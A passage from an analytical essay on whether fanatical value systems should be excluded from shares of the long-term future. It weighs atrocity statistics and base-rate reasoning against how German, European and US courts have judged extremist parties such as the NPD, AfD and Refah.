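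Other choices are also debatable. The researchers split the Second World War into three entries, and they say that adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the top ten, leaving seven fanatical entries. They counted all deaths in the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt, two nineteenth-century wars in China, though they estimate that only about half came from direct violence. They consider the Dungan figure especially uncertain. Even the overall death toll is uncertain. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, estimates that mass killings since 1900 have killed between 80 and 200 million people.

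The claim that fanatics were involved in most of these deaths still holds under every change I have tried here using the researchers' own figures, so it is probably right. But it covers only the deliberate killing of humans since 1800. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. The researchers also leave out factory farming, although they call it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. They focus on intentional killing because it reveals what people ultimately want, and they expect people's ultimate wants to matter more as technology removes accidental harms. That is a reasonable way to predict deliberate cruelty, but it makes ordinary societies look safer than they would if everyone's suffering counted.

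### From killers who were fanatics to fanatics who kill

For a decision about exclusion, 69 percent is the wrong kind of number. It is the share of deaths for which fanatics were responsible, whereas the decision depends on the share of fanatical systems that cause grave suffering. These can be very different. Suppose, with invented figures, that historians could list 1,000 movements:

| | Caused a major atrocity | Did not | Frequency |
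|---|---|---|---|
| 200 fanatical movements | 8 | 192 | 4% |
| 800 other movements | 2 | 798 | 0.25% |

Fanatics committed 80 percent of the atrocities in this record, but only 4 percent of the fanatical movements committed any. Reading the 80 percent as the chance that a fanatical movement will commit an atrocity would overstate the danger twentyfold. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The police figures in *United States v. Vue* were easy to misread in the same way, since they gave the proportion of smuggling cases that involved Hmong people, not the proportion of Hmong people who smuggled.

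Fanaticism is still a serious warning sign in this example. A fanatical movement is 16 times as likely to commit an atrocity as a non-fanatical one. Fanaticism is present in 80 percent of the movements that committed atrocities and about 19 percent of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 4.1. The odds of an atrocity are therefore 8:192 for fanatical movements, compared with 10:990 for movements in general.

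Whether 4 percent is enough for exclusion depends on the threshold. Of the two low thresholds used earlier, the 1 percent threshold excludes the fanatical movement and the 10 percent threshold does not. Whoever would get the movement's share instead also poses a 0.25 percent risk, but allowing for that hardly changes either threshold.

Nobody knows how many fanatical movements there have been. If there were 2,000 instead of 200, the frequency would be 0.4 percent, and if there were 20, it would be 40 percent. Small sects that hurt nobody are the easiest for historians to miss, and missing them would make the class look more dangerous than it was.

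But a movement may have done no harm only because it never had the chance. Suppose only 20 of the 200 fanatical movements ever controlled a state, and those 20 include all 8 that committed atrocities. Then 40 percent of the fanatical movements with power committed atrocities, which is far above both thresholds. If 400 of the other movements also held power, only 0.5 percent of those 400 did. These figures are more relevant than the first ones because a share of the future is a form of power. The researchers add that advanced AI could let a small group do enormous harm without controlling a state. If so, the fact that a movement never held power would be even less reassuring.

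The frequency also depends on how severe a harm must be to count. The researchers identified Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. None of the three has killed nearly as many people as the worst regimes of the twentieth century. However, most of North Korea's 26 million people live in poverty and fear, and torture is practiced in its prison camps. If that is grave suffering, counting only the largest massacres understates how often fanatical states cause it.

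*How big are risks from non-state actors?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives annual rates of terrorist attacks per million members of various groups over roughly a decade. Dividing attacks by membership is the right approach, and the rates could help police judge how dangerous a group's members are. But a value system's adherents could include very few terrorists and still govern cruelly. A similar table of cruel rule by value system would need a list of everyone who held power, including those who did nothing memorable with it.

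### When the definition includes violence

The researchers define fanaticism partly by willingness to use violence, so it is not surprising that fanatics commit more violence than other people. A sect whose members are certain and hateful but refuse to hurt anyone doesn't count as fully fanatical, so the comparison leaves out its peaceful record.

Suppose that, in the invented example, 600 of the 800 other movements are just as certain and hateful as the fanatics but reject violence, and that none of them committed an atrocity. A class defined by certainty and hatred alone would then have 800 members and 8 atrocities, a frequency of 1 percent. The 200 movements without this combination committed 2 atrocities, which is also 1 percent. Certainty and hatred would predict nothing by themselves, and all the predictive value would come from the willingness to use violence. The real figures may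 be different, but a list of atrocities isn't enough to determine them.

As with System B's command to torture dissenters, a class defined by accepting mass killing as a means is not quite naked evidence. But the accusers first have to show that the movement belongs to that class. If they have only shown that a sect is dogmatic and dislikes outsiders, they can't use the record of movements that also embraced violence.

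Hindsight is another danger, because it is easy to see a willingness to kill in the early writings of people who later killed millions. The researchers point out that Hitler published his racial theories almost a decade before he took power, and that Lenin called for a "war of extermination" in 1906. These examples show that the signs can come early enough to be useful, but both men went on to rule. To find out how well violent writing predicts atrocities, one would also have to count the people who wrote equally violent pamphlets and never acted on them.

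One critic objected that selecting intentional killings and then finding that fanatics were to blame is circular. The researchers replied that people also kill intentionally for land, money or personal glory, as in the Congo. This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but it doesn't address the problem in the definition, because a movement that kills for ideological reasons automatically has one of the three traits.

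### Conquerors, colonizers and liberals

Other critics doubt that ideology caused the killing at all. On their view, other motives drove it, and just as many people would have died without the ideology. One argued that the Mongols simply wanted an empire, so abolishing fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan.

The researchers replied that a wand that prevented eight of the ten worst recent atrocities would be doing fairly well. They added that Genghis Khan may have come to believe heaven had destined him to rule. The critic found this weak, since the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The researchers' better reply was that a conqueror who only wants land has no reason to torture anyone forever and might accept a trade.

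*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) combines the two explanations. Its model starts from the desire for territory and adds the effects of identity, which divides people into "us" and "them". In data from 1800 to 2020, Eswaran finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and religion more strongly than ethnicity. This suggests that belief systems do matter. But an association across many atrocities doesn't show which religions or ideologies would be safe with a share of the future, and most religious people don't belong to any movement that has killed anyone.

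The Mongols' critic argued that atrocities happen when one side is much stronger than the other. In his view, European colonizers could conquer the Americas, Australia and much of Africa because they had better weapons, and they would have done so for material reasons whatever they believed. He therefore preferred spreading power widely to worrying about ideology. The researchers answered that the United States was overwhelmingly dominant from about 1990 to 2015, an unusually peaceful period, so the values of whoever holds power must matter more. The critic replied that values can change, and that a benevolent ruler may not stay benevolent.

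Both could be right, since a fanatic without power is usually harmless and a powerful state without cruel aims may do little harm. But if the critic is even partly right, exclusion creates a risk that the death tolls don't reflect. Taking resources away from a distrusted group makes everyone else relatively stronger, and would leave the group less able to defend itself if the majority later became cruel.

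An Indonesian sociologist raised a more uncomfortable case, the massacres of 1965 and 1966, in which Indonesian anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people. Western governments that claimed to be defending freedom gave the killers encouragement and intelligence. She argued that an ideology can be dangerous because its followers think of it as neutral and reasonable. The researchers agreed that the massacres were among the century's worst atrocities and that the United States shared responsibility. But they blamed fanatical anti-communism and said Western governments had betrayed liberal principles by supporting it.

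Other critics noticed that communists can say the same thing. If the crimes of liberal governments are betrayals of liberalism, perhaps Stalin's crimes were betrayals of communism. The dispute hardly affects the total, since moving a million deaths from one column to another would change the fanatical share by less than half a percentage point. But it affects the classes a good deal, because if people reclassify liberals as fanatics whenever they support a massacre, no massacre can count against liberalism.

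The researchers have a stronger reply, which concerns how each system works. Liberal governments usually have to hide such crimes from their own courts, newspapers and voters, and the United States eventually released many of the documents. A revolutionary party that abolishes independent courts and a free press deliberately removes the means of correcting its mistakes. Readers can check this claim without first deciding which historical figures were true liberals or true communists.

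The comparison also depends on how one treats colonial rule. The researchers attribute less than 3 percent of the deaths to democracies. Including the famines in British India and counting Britain as a democracy at the time would raise that figure to more than 10 percent. One critic mentioned that British officials used classical liberal ideas to justify doing little about major famines. The researchers accept that colonialism and laissez-faire economics made the famines worse, but they see a moral and predictive difference between letting people starve and trying to kill them.

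Another reader warned that concern for the long-term future could produce fanatics, because an enormous future good might seem to justify any means now. The researchers agreed this was a risk. So the people most interested in excluding fanatics may belong to a movement that could become fanatical, and they would need to apply their test to themselves.

### Whether fanatics belong in a long reflection

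The researchers start with the case for including everybody. Equal representation is fair, and it is an obvious arrangement for people who can't agree on another. A long reflection that includes many viewpoints is also more likely to lead to the moral truth, if there is one, or to principles that survive criticism from all sides. Even if only a few participants reach the best moral view, they can trade with everyone else and still get much of what they want.

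The researchers doubt that these advantages extend to fanatics. People who are certain they already have the truth would rather lock in their beliefs and silence dissent than learn. Helping them reflect might not work either, because someone who regards doubt as a sin may wish, on reflection, to be even more devout.

Trade may also fail. A person who values bliss and a person who values wisdom could agree to create people who are both happy and wise, but Nazi ideology required the elimination of Jews, so no such arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. Some fanatics also treat compromise as betrayal. Islamist militants assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981 for making peace with Israel, and a Jewish extremist assassinated Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 for making concessions to the Palestinians. Other fanatics object to so much, including most music and books,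 that nearly any future that appeals to other people would offend them.

These reasons are predictions from the traits of fanatics, and they would be about as strong if no fanatic had ever killed anyone. The researchers seem to agree, since one of them said that fanaticism would still be worrying if it had caused only a few atrocities. This makes their argument less vulnerable to the complaint about naked statistics, because we don't need a base rate to predict that a person who refuses to listen will contribute little to a discussion.

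However, the argument requires evidence that a particular group won't listen or trade, and fanatical regimes have sometimes been more flexible than their slogans. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, despite regarding each other as ideological enemies. Some members of fanatical movements go along out of fear or in hope of promotion, and the researchers think many sincere fanatics can eventually reform.

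Unwillingness to revise beliefs is also too common to work as a test by itself. The researchers cite one study in which about a fifth of Western participants leaned against the idea that beliefs should follow the evidence, and a survey in which 30 percent of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. Most of these people are not fanatics. A long reflection that admitted only open-minded people would exclude a large part of humanity, and the organizers would probably overestimate their own open-mindedness.

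A group that contributes badly to a discussion may still be a safe owner of a planet. A pacifist sect with total certainty might add nothing to a long reflection but run its own affairs without harming anyone. A polite and open-minded government might argue well but farm animals cruelly. So the researchers' points about learning support limiting a group's say more than denying it resources. Their points about trade apply to both measures.

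The researchers say that participation can be partial. A governing body could hear everyone while limiting which outcomes it may approve. The main limit they suggest is a universal ban on inflicting extreme suffering. They also warn that trying to remove fanatics from power whatever the consequences could start a war. They leave open who would decide what is intolerable.

### Who would create a hell?

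The researchers' most original evidence is a survey about eternal punishment. They recruited 3,082 adults in six countries and analyzed the answers of the 1,084 who passed attention checks and met other criteria, such as saying they had answered honestly. One question asked whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever.

The researchers called an answer "consistent and concerning" only if the participant agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked separately how long the punishment should last, and said elsewhere that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. They applied the same rule to two similar questions:

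| Consistent and concerning answers | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want a system of such punishment | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures are surprisingly high, but the researchers give many reasons for caution. People answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and some may have rushed to earn more per hour. A participant who agreed with the statement about hell may just have been expressing strong disapproval of evil people. The samples were not representative, the translations may have changed the meaning, and many answers were inconsistent. In Pakistan, only 13 percent of participants met the criteria. Of those, 51 percent agreed that people should create hell, but only 10.5 percent also gave matching answers to both other questions.

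Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The researchers used one recruitment service for the British and American samples and another for the other four countries, so some of the difference may come from who signs up for each service. Religion does not explain the pattern. Most people in the Chinese sample were atheists or agnostics, yet China is in the higher group, while mostly Muslim Pakistan is in the lower one with the United States and Britain.

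Support for creating hell correlated modestly with several measures of fanaticism (coefficients between 0.26 and 0.37). Many people who scored high on these measures must have rejected the idea of hell, and some who scored low must have accepted it. Knowing that someone is a fanatic would therefore be a poor substitute for asking what she wants.

A survey answer is direct but weak evidence of the respondent's own aims. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky once described in detail how he would like Hitler to suffer, and insisted that he would never want anyone to act on this. An anonymous answer on a rating scale can't distinguish him from someone who would really build a torture chamber. A detailed plan, or an attempt to carry one out that required sacrifice, would be much stronger evidence.

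For anyone else in the same country or religion, the survey is class evidence. If 20 percent of a group's members want to create a hell, then on this evidence alone, a member whom nobody has asked has a 20 percent chance of wanting to. Excluding her on that basis would be like suing a spectator at a rodeo just because one in five spectators had sneaked in.

The answer is less clear for a whole value system. If a fifth of its members are vengeful, that could be enough to make it dangerous, but their wishes may contradict the system itself. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has called for humans to build a hell, and Christianity and Islam both reserve that judgment for God. Someone deciding whether to exclude either religion would need to know whether its scriptures or its most vengeful members were more likely to determine how it used its share.

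## What evidence about one value system would be, and how courts demand it for political parties

What counts as evidence against a value system depends on the charge. Schauer made a similar point about courts when he objected that the rodeo organizers would have to accuse A of one particular unpaid entry. People dividing up the long-term future may not have to name a victim and a date, but "System B is dangerous" could mean at least four things, and good evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

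| Charge against B | What its accusers would have to show | Evidence they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Past act | Adherents tortured particular people, and did it because of B | Witnesses and records, plus a link between the crime and the doctrine |
| Stated aim | B's teachers really do want followers to torture dissenters | Texts, plus proof that today's teachers take them literally |
| Disposition | Adherents would obey the command if they could | Occasions when they could have hurt dissenters and nobody would have stopped them |
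| Forecast | Adherents will torture people if they get this share | All of the above, plus facts about the share, such as who could inspect it |

Proof of a past act justifies punishing the people who did it, who may all be dead. Only the forecast matters directly for deciding how to divide up the future. It is also the hardest charge to prove, so accusers will be tempted to prove a stated aim and then act as if they had proved the forecast.

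Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure that B's leaders mean the command to torture dissenters literally. If the leaders do mean it, there is a 50 percent chance that adherents would obey it once in power, and then a 60 percent chance that nobody could stop them. The risk of torture by this route is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 28.5 percent. The investigators have proved the aim to a criminal standard, but they haven't shown that torture is more likely than not. The risk is still high enough for exclusion if the threshold is 10 percent, but B's accusers then have to defend that low threshold, and can't just cite the 95 percent certainty about the leaders' aim.

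A value system can also cause grave suffering without any cruel aim. If a doctrine's followers have never thought about animals, investigators will find no command or wish to hurt animals, but the followers might fill a planet with factory farms. Investigators can identify that danger only by predicting what the followers would do, and the best evidence for that prediction might be what they eat.

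### Texts

A doctrine's authoritative writings are the obvious evidence to start with, since outsiders can read them and adherents accept their authority. They also satisfy the causal and sensitivity tests better than a region's record does.

However, a critic can find almost anything in a long scripture. Suppose that 95 percent of harmful systems with long scriptures have at least one passage that praises cruelty, and so do 90 percent of harmless ones. Finding such a passage then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. If the risk that the system is harmful was 20 percent before the critic found the passage, it is 21 percent afterward.

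The passages teachers choose from the book are much better evidence. If half of the harmful systems teach a cruel command to schoolchildren, and only 2 percent of the harmless ones do, then finding it in a schoolbook has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises the probability that the system is harmful from the same 20 percent to 86 percent. But cruel commands are easier to remove from schoolbooks than from scriptures. Leaders who know that inspectors are coming can print a gentler edition and still teach the command aloud.

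Investigators of a new doctrine might have only a ten-page manifesto. They could read all of it and still not know which sentences its followers will care about in a century, because no tradition of interpretation exists yet.

### The conduct of adherents

Evidence of what adherents have done resembles the individualized evidence that courts prefer, but using it against a value system requires generalizing from members to the group. Suppose witnesses have proved beyond doubt that 40 of B's 50,000 adherents beat up dissenters last year. Each case might be strong enough for a conviction, but to use the cases against B, someone has to infer what B leads its adherents to do from what these 40 did. That inference could be as weak as the one from A's neighbors to A.

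Comparing B with the rest of the population would help. If 35 in every 50,000 of B's neighbors also beat somebody up over politics or religion last year, the 40 cases are very little evidence about B, because a difference of five could easily be chance. If the neighbors' figure is 2, something about B or the people who join it probably explains the difference. Even then, B might attract violent people without making anybody more violent.

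The connection between the attackers and the system is often more informative than the number of attacks. One beating that B's leaders ordered is stronger evidence against B than 40 that they knew nothing about. It also counts against B if its leaders hid or promoted the attackers, and in B's favor if they handed the attackers to the police before any outsider had heard of the crime.

### Power, dissent and compromise

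The best evidence of a disposition is how adherents behaved when they were free to act as they liked. If B's adherents have governed a province for a century, investigators can examine its prisons. They still have to allow for circumstances, since a government may be cruel because it is losing a war, or lenient because a stronger neighbor is watching. They also have to consider that one province under one dynasty may count as only one case.

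A new value system has no record in power. If people demand such a record before excluding a system, every new system gets a share, and if they demand one before admitting a system, no new system ever does. But almost every group has some power. Even a small sect has power over its children, junior members and animals, and investigators could learn a good deal from how it treats them.

Investigators could also look at what happens to members who disagree, such as whether a woman who stops believing in B can keep her house, her job and contact with her children. A group can be cruel to its own dissenters long before it controls a state, so this test works on systems too young for other tests. But former members who were treated badly are more likely to talk to investigators than those who drifted away on good terms. A persecuted sect may also expel critics because it fears informers. And a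 group that treats its own critics well may still mistreat outsiders, just as a democracy with a free press can rule a colony brutally.

Finally, people can offer a value system's adherents a compromise and see how they respond. This is closer to an experiment than anything else on the list, and it works even if the system has no history. But refusing a compromise is weak evidence of cruelty. Many abolitionists refused to compromise over slavery, and a pacifist sect might turn down a generous offer that required it to pay for an army. Accepting may prove little too, because adherents of a harmful system could fake good conduct to get their share.

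A carefully chosen offer might still separate the two kinds of adherents. Suppose B can have a full share if it permanently gives up the power to punish dissenters, or nine-tenths of a share if it keeps that power. Followers who have ignored the command for generations should be happy to give up a power they never use. Followers who care more about torturing dissenters than about a tenth of their share would rather take the smaller share. They might pretend otherwise if they expected to be excluded for that choice, but the pretense harms nobody if the promise is binding. If it isn't binding, investigators learn little from B's acceptance.

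### How German judges proved a party's aims

Courts have faced many of these problems when deciding whether to ban political parties. The closest legal test is probably Germany's. Under Article 21 of its constitution, the Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behavior show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) notes that the Federal Constitutional Court has banned only two parties in its 75 years. It banned the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazi party, in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

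In January 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a request by the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the German states, to ban the far-right National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD). The judges found that the party aimed to replace democracy with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community" and was working systematically toward this. They still unanimously refused to ban it because they saw no sign that the party could succeed, as the court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains.

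The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) and the reasons that follow them first define what a party can be banned for opposing. This is the free democratic basic order, which covers only what a free constitutional state cannot do without, namely human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may campaign to abolish the federal states or bring back a king, since centralized countries and constitutional monarchies can be free too. A similarly narrow definition of the grounds for exclusion would be sensible for value systems. Otherwise the people in charge could exclude a doctrine merely because they dislike its views.

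The court looks for a party's real aims, whatever the party claims. Judges may consult its program, its leaders' speeches, its training materials, its newspapers and the writers it treats as authorities, so a party can't protect itself by publishing a harmless program. Investigators would need much the same evidence to find out whether B's command is no longer followed in practice, since training materials and speeches show how a movement uses its founding texts.

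Judges also have to be sure that the party wrote the evidence. An earlier attempt to ban the NPD collapsed in 2003 because the state had informants among the party's leaders. In the later case, the judges required the authorities to stop using informants at that level and refused any application based mainly on material that informants had played a crucial part in writing. Inspectors who planted informants in a sect's temples would face the same risk, because the sermons they used as evidence against the sect might be their own informants' work.

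The judges also made a smaller ruling on bare statistics. The Bundesrat submitted figures on the criminal convictions of the NPD's national and state leaders without naming the leaders. The judges replied that they could not use the figures as evidence in that form, and the Bundesrat then sent a version with names. These figures were about the party in question, unlike the market share in the bus case. But without names, the NPD could hardly have challenged any particular conviction or shown that it was unrelated to politics.

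### What resembling the Nazis proved

The NPD case also involved a class with about the worst record in history. The Bundesrat argued that the NPD was similar in nature to National Socialism and supported this with an opinion from the Institute of Contemporary History. The judges agreed that the two were similar, citing the party's antisemitism, its idea of the people's community, its use of Nazi songs and symbols, and its praise for leading Nazis.

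But they ruled that similarity alone could not justify a ban. It was only an indication that the party had anti-constitutional aims, and the state still had to prove everything else Article 21 requires.

The indication was also more like the evidence against System B than the evidence against System A. The judges reasoned that the central principles of National Socialism, such as racism and the absolute authority of a leader, are themselves incompatible with human dignity and democracy. They did not reason that most parties resembling the Nazis had gone on to commit atrocities. If a party glorifies people who held those principles, it probably shares them, even if it has left them out of its program. A resemblance unrelated to those principles would presumably not have counted against a party.

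History mattered more directly when Germans wrote the rule. The drafters of the Basic Law had seen the Nazis use democratic freedoms to destroy democracy, and they included party bans to prevent that from happening again. The experience gave them a reason to create a procedure that could apply to any party, but anyone seeking a ban still had to prove the case against the particular party. Defenders of the middle view would use the record of a class in roughly the same way.

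### Whose acts count

The judges dealt with the generalization from adherents to the party by asking what the party had to do with each act. The rules depend on who did it:

| Who acted | When the act counts against the party |
|---|---|
| Party leaders, party newspapers, leaders of its sub-organizations | Generally always |
| Ordinary members | The act was political, and the party approved or condoned it |
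| Supporters who are not members | Generally only if the party influenced or approved the behavior |
| Outsiders who commit crimes | The party helped them, had personal links with them, or its members took part |

The Bundesrat had argued for a broader rule, under which a party would be responsible for crimes committed in a political climate it had helped create. The judges rejected this rule. If a member acts on his own, they ask whether the party knew and could reasonably have disciplined or expelled him. Under this approach, the 40 proven beatings would count against B only if its leaders had encouraged or tolerated them.

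The rules work well for a party because it has an executive committee and can expel people, but many value systems have no such committee and no way to expel anyone. Nobody can speak for utilitarianism or expel a utilitarian, so nobody has the authority to condone what utilitarians do. If people applied the German rules strictly, a doctrine without leaders could hardly ever be held responsible for its adherents' actions, however many of them committed the same crime for the same reason. A centrally led doctrine such as System D would be much easier to convict, even if its adherents behaved better.

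One could relax the rules for leaderless doctrines and accept a consistent pattern of conduct as evidence instead. German judges do something slightly similar when they ask whether an act reflects a "fundamental tendency" in the party. But finding a tendency requires deciding how many adherents must behave a certain way and whom to compare them with, so the reference class problem arises again.

### A realistic chance of success

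The NPD avoided a ban because of how the judges read the word "seek". They stressed that a ban applies to an organization, not its ideas, so a party can be banned only if it actively works toward its aims rather than just professing them. The NPD did that, but the judges also required "specific and weighty indications" that it might succeed, which they called potentiality.

This was a change from 1956, when the court was willing to ban the Communist Party even if the party had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018), a note on the case, explains that a party's aims were enough for a ban under the old approach, while the new one makes the timing of a ban important.

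The judges looked at the NPD's membership, money, election results and alliances. In more than fifty years it had never permanently held seats in a state parliament. It had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and the other parties in the national and state parliaments refused to work with it. It seemed to dominate the tiny village of Jamel, but the judges considered that a special case. They would probably have ruled differently if the party had systematically used force or scared people out of taking part in politics, even in a limited area. They treated force as a weighty sign that a party might succeed, and also as a sign of its aims.

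The court never put a number on potentiality or weighed expected harms. A legal probabilist might object that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of another Nazi state justifies banning a party with 6,000 members. But the judges called a ban a "double-edged" weapon because it interferes with the free formation of political opinion that it is supposed to protect. They left individual threats and assaults by NPD members to the police and the criminal courts.

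The case note adds that bans can backfire by driving supporters underground or toward violence. Someone worried about this may want to ban a party early, before it has many followers to resist, while someone who cares only about the risk to democracy may prefer to wait until the party could win. In the note's example, an antidemocratic party has 15 of 100 seats in parliament and no coalition partner. It might be too weak to ban if the concern is the risk to democracy, but already too strong if the concern is backlash.

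### The AfD

Germans are now arguing about Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party whose strength is not in doubt. It has millions of voters and won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. Its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, will stand for election as the state's premier on December 8, and would be the first AfD premier of any state. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the party wants and whether its most extreme members speak for all of it.

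In May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency upgraded the AfD from a "suspected case" to a "confirmed right-wing extremist" organization. The agency argued that the dominant view in the party defined the German people by ethnic descent, and that this was the basis for constant agitation against migrants and Muslims. The AfD sued three days later. In *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), the Cologne Administrative Court announced that it had largely granted the party's urgent request. The agency may not use the new label until the court decides the main case, and the hearing is due to begin on March 10, 2027.

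The label does not ban the party, which would take a separate case in the Constitutional Court. But the Cologne ruling shows how hard it can be to establish a large party's character, even when an intelligence agency has studied it for years and its politicians give speeches every day. People judging a small, secretive sect would usually have much less evidence.

German lawyers disagree about how a case to ban the AfD would end. ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 signed an open letter asking for proceedings to start at once, because they believe the party's policies violate human dignity and democracy. ntv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026) reports that Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, thinks a ban has no chance and that trying for one would be unwise.

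Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running log of the dispute, describes an August 2026 proposal by Cem Özdemir, a Green state premier, and Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defense minister, to proceed against only part of the party. They want a case against the AfD's ethnic nationalists that focuses on the branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. This could spare members elsewhere who reject those views. But whoever chooses the branches partly decides the result, as a historian does when counting seven sects as one system or as seven. The same choice would arise for B if the temples in one province taught the command and those in the next ignored it.

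Only the federal government, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can apply for a ban on the AfD, and none had done so as of early December 2026. Germany's interior ministers ended a conference on December 4 without agreeing on any further steps, according to Knauth's *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026). Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's leaders, expects an application in 2027, according to the Schwarzwälder Bote's *AfD-Parteichefin Alice Weidel rechnet 2027 mit Verbotsantrag* (2026).

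Officials have taken precautions that require no verdict on the AfD's aims. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the Bundestag recently approved a reform that would let the intelligence services share less with a state if there were factual signs of a serious security risk. The interior ministers have also dropped their unanimity rule, so 13 of the 16 states can now outvote an obstructive minister. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, pointed out that this rule could also apply to a future minister from Berlin, where left-wing parties are negotiating a coalition. Rules like these limit what a dangerous participant could do while placing very little burden on a harmless one.

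### Refah Partisi and the danger of waiting

The European Court of Human Rights considered the question of timing in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey*. Refah, an Islamist party, had won about 22 percent of the vote in Turkey's 1995 general election and was leading a coalition government when the chief prosecutor applied to dissolve it in 1997. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998, and the European court upheld the decision in 2003.

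The European judges required plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent", a phrase that *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* discusses at length. They thought Refah met this test because it had a real chance of carrying out its plans. They did not blame the Turkish courts for waiting until the danger had taken shape, or for acting before Refah had introduced its laws. The German judges in the NPD case thought their own history justified acting somewhat sooner. They required only that the party's success be possible, not probable.

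The evidence against Refah came mainly from its politicians' speeches and conduct, not from its official program. Some had called for Islamic law, or for separate legal systems for people of different religions, and some had left open the use of force. The judges attributed these statements to the party partly because it had put the speakers forward for important posts and had not disciplined them in time. The party expelled several of them only after the prosecutor had applied to have it dissolved, so the judges gave it little credit.

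The judges in the Refah case also used something like a record of the whole class of movements. They observed that religious fundamentalist movements had taken power in other countries and built the kind of society they wanted, and they held that a state may oppose such movements in light of its historical experience. But they also had evidence about what Refah's own leaders had said. Dissolving a religious party without examining it, because of what others had done abroad, would go much further.

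### What the Communist Party taught John Noto

The US Supreme Court was stricter about this in *Noto v. United States* (1961). Prosecutors charged John Noto, a member of the Communist Party, under a law that made it a crime to be an active member of a group that one knew to advocate overthrowing the government by force. They relied heavily on communist classics and testimony about what the party taught. The Court unanimously reversed his conviction.

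Justice Harlan distinguished teaching people that violence is morally necessary from preparing them to commit it. Prosecutors needed evidence of a call to violence that was strong and widespread enough to attribute to the party as a whole, not just to a small part of it. He added that a court must judge a defendant "upon the particular evidence in a particular record", so nobody could fill gaps in the evidence with common assumptions about what communists believed.

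On the same day, the court upheld the conviction of another member of the same party, Junius Scales, because the prosecutors in his trial had produced better evidence of what the party taught. Although the party either advocated violence or did not, the court could reach different results because each trial concerned only one person's liability and depended on what the prosecutors in that trial had proved. People deciding whether a value system should get a share need one answer for the whole system, so they would have to pool all the evidence anyone has found.

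Under Harlan's approach, B's rulebook alone would probably not be enough. A command to torture is less abstract than a theory of revolution, but investigators would still have to show that B's teachers were urging people to carry it out. If B's teachers wrote only that dissenters deserve to suffer, the case against them would be even weaker.

### How far the comparison goes

German judges could safely spare the NPD because refusing to ban it gave it no new power, and it remained a tiny party surrounded by much stronger ones. People dividing up the future would be deciding whether to give a group power, so they can't assume from its present weakness that it will stay harmless. The NPD could be no threat to German democracy and still be a terrible choice to govern a planet. Its case therefore supports leaving a weak but cruel sect alone, but not granting it territory.

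Bans also target organizations. After the Turkish ruling, many of Refah's politicians moved to a new party. The Constitutional Court dissolved that party in 2001, and some of them then helped found the party that won the next general election. They kept their convictions and much of their political influence. If B's adherents lost any share of the future, they could not avoid the exclusion by registering under another name, because it would apply to B's aims.

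In that respect exclusion is harsher than a party ban, which might be a reason to demand better evidence, but in other respects it is milder. A ban on the NPD would have dissolved the party and let the state confiscate its assets, whereas Clara would keep her property if her values were excluded. It is hard to say which would be worse for her without knowing how much she cares about distant galaxies.

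Judges can also change their minds about a party. The 2017 ruling was about the NPD's prospects at the time, and the Bundesrat could have applied again if the party had grown. A permanent division of the future would allow no second application, which is another reason to wait for more evidence.

Germany has since introduced a temporary sanction against parties. Six months after the NPD ruling, an amendment to the Basic Law allowed the Constitutional Court to cut off public funding to parties that oppose the constitutional order but are too weak to ban. In January 2024 the court cut off funding to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. Extending the exclusion will require a new application to the court.
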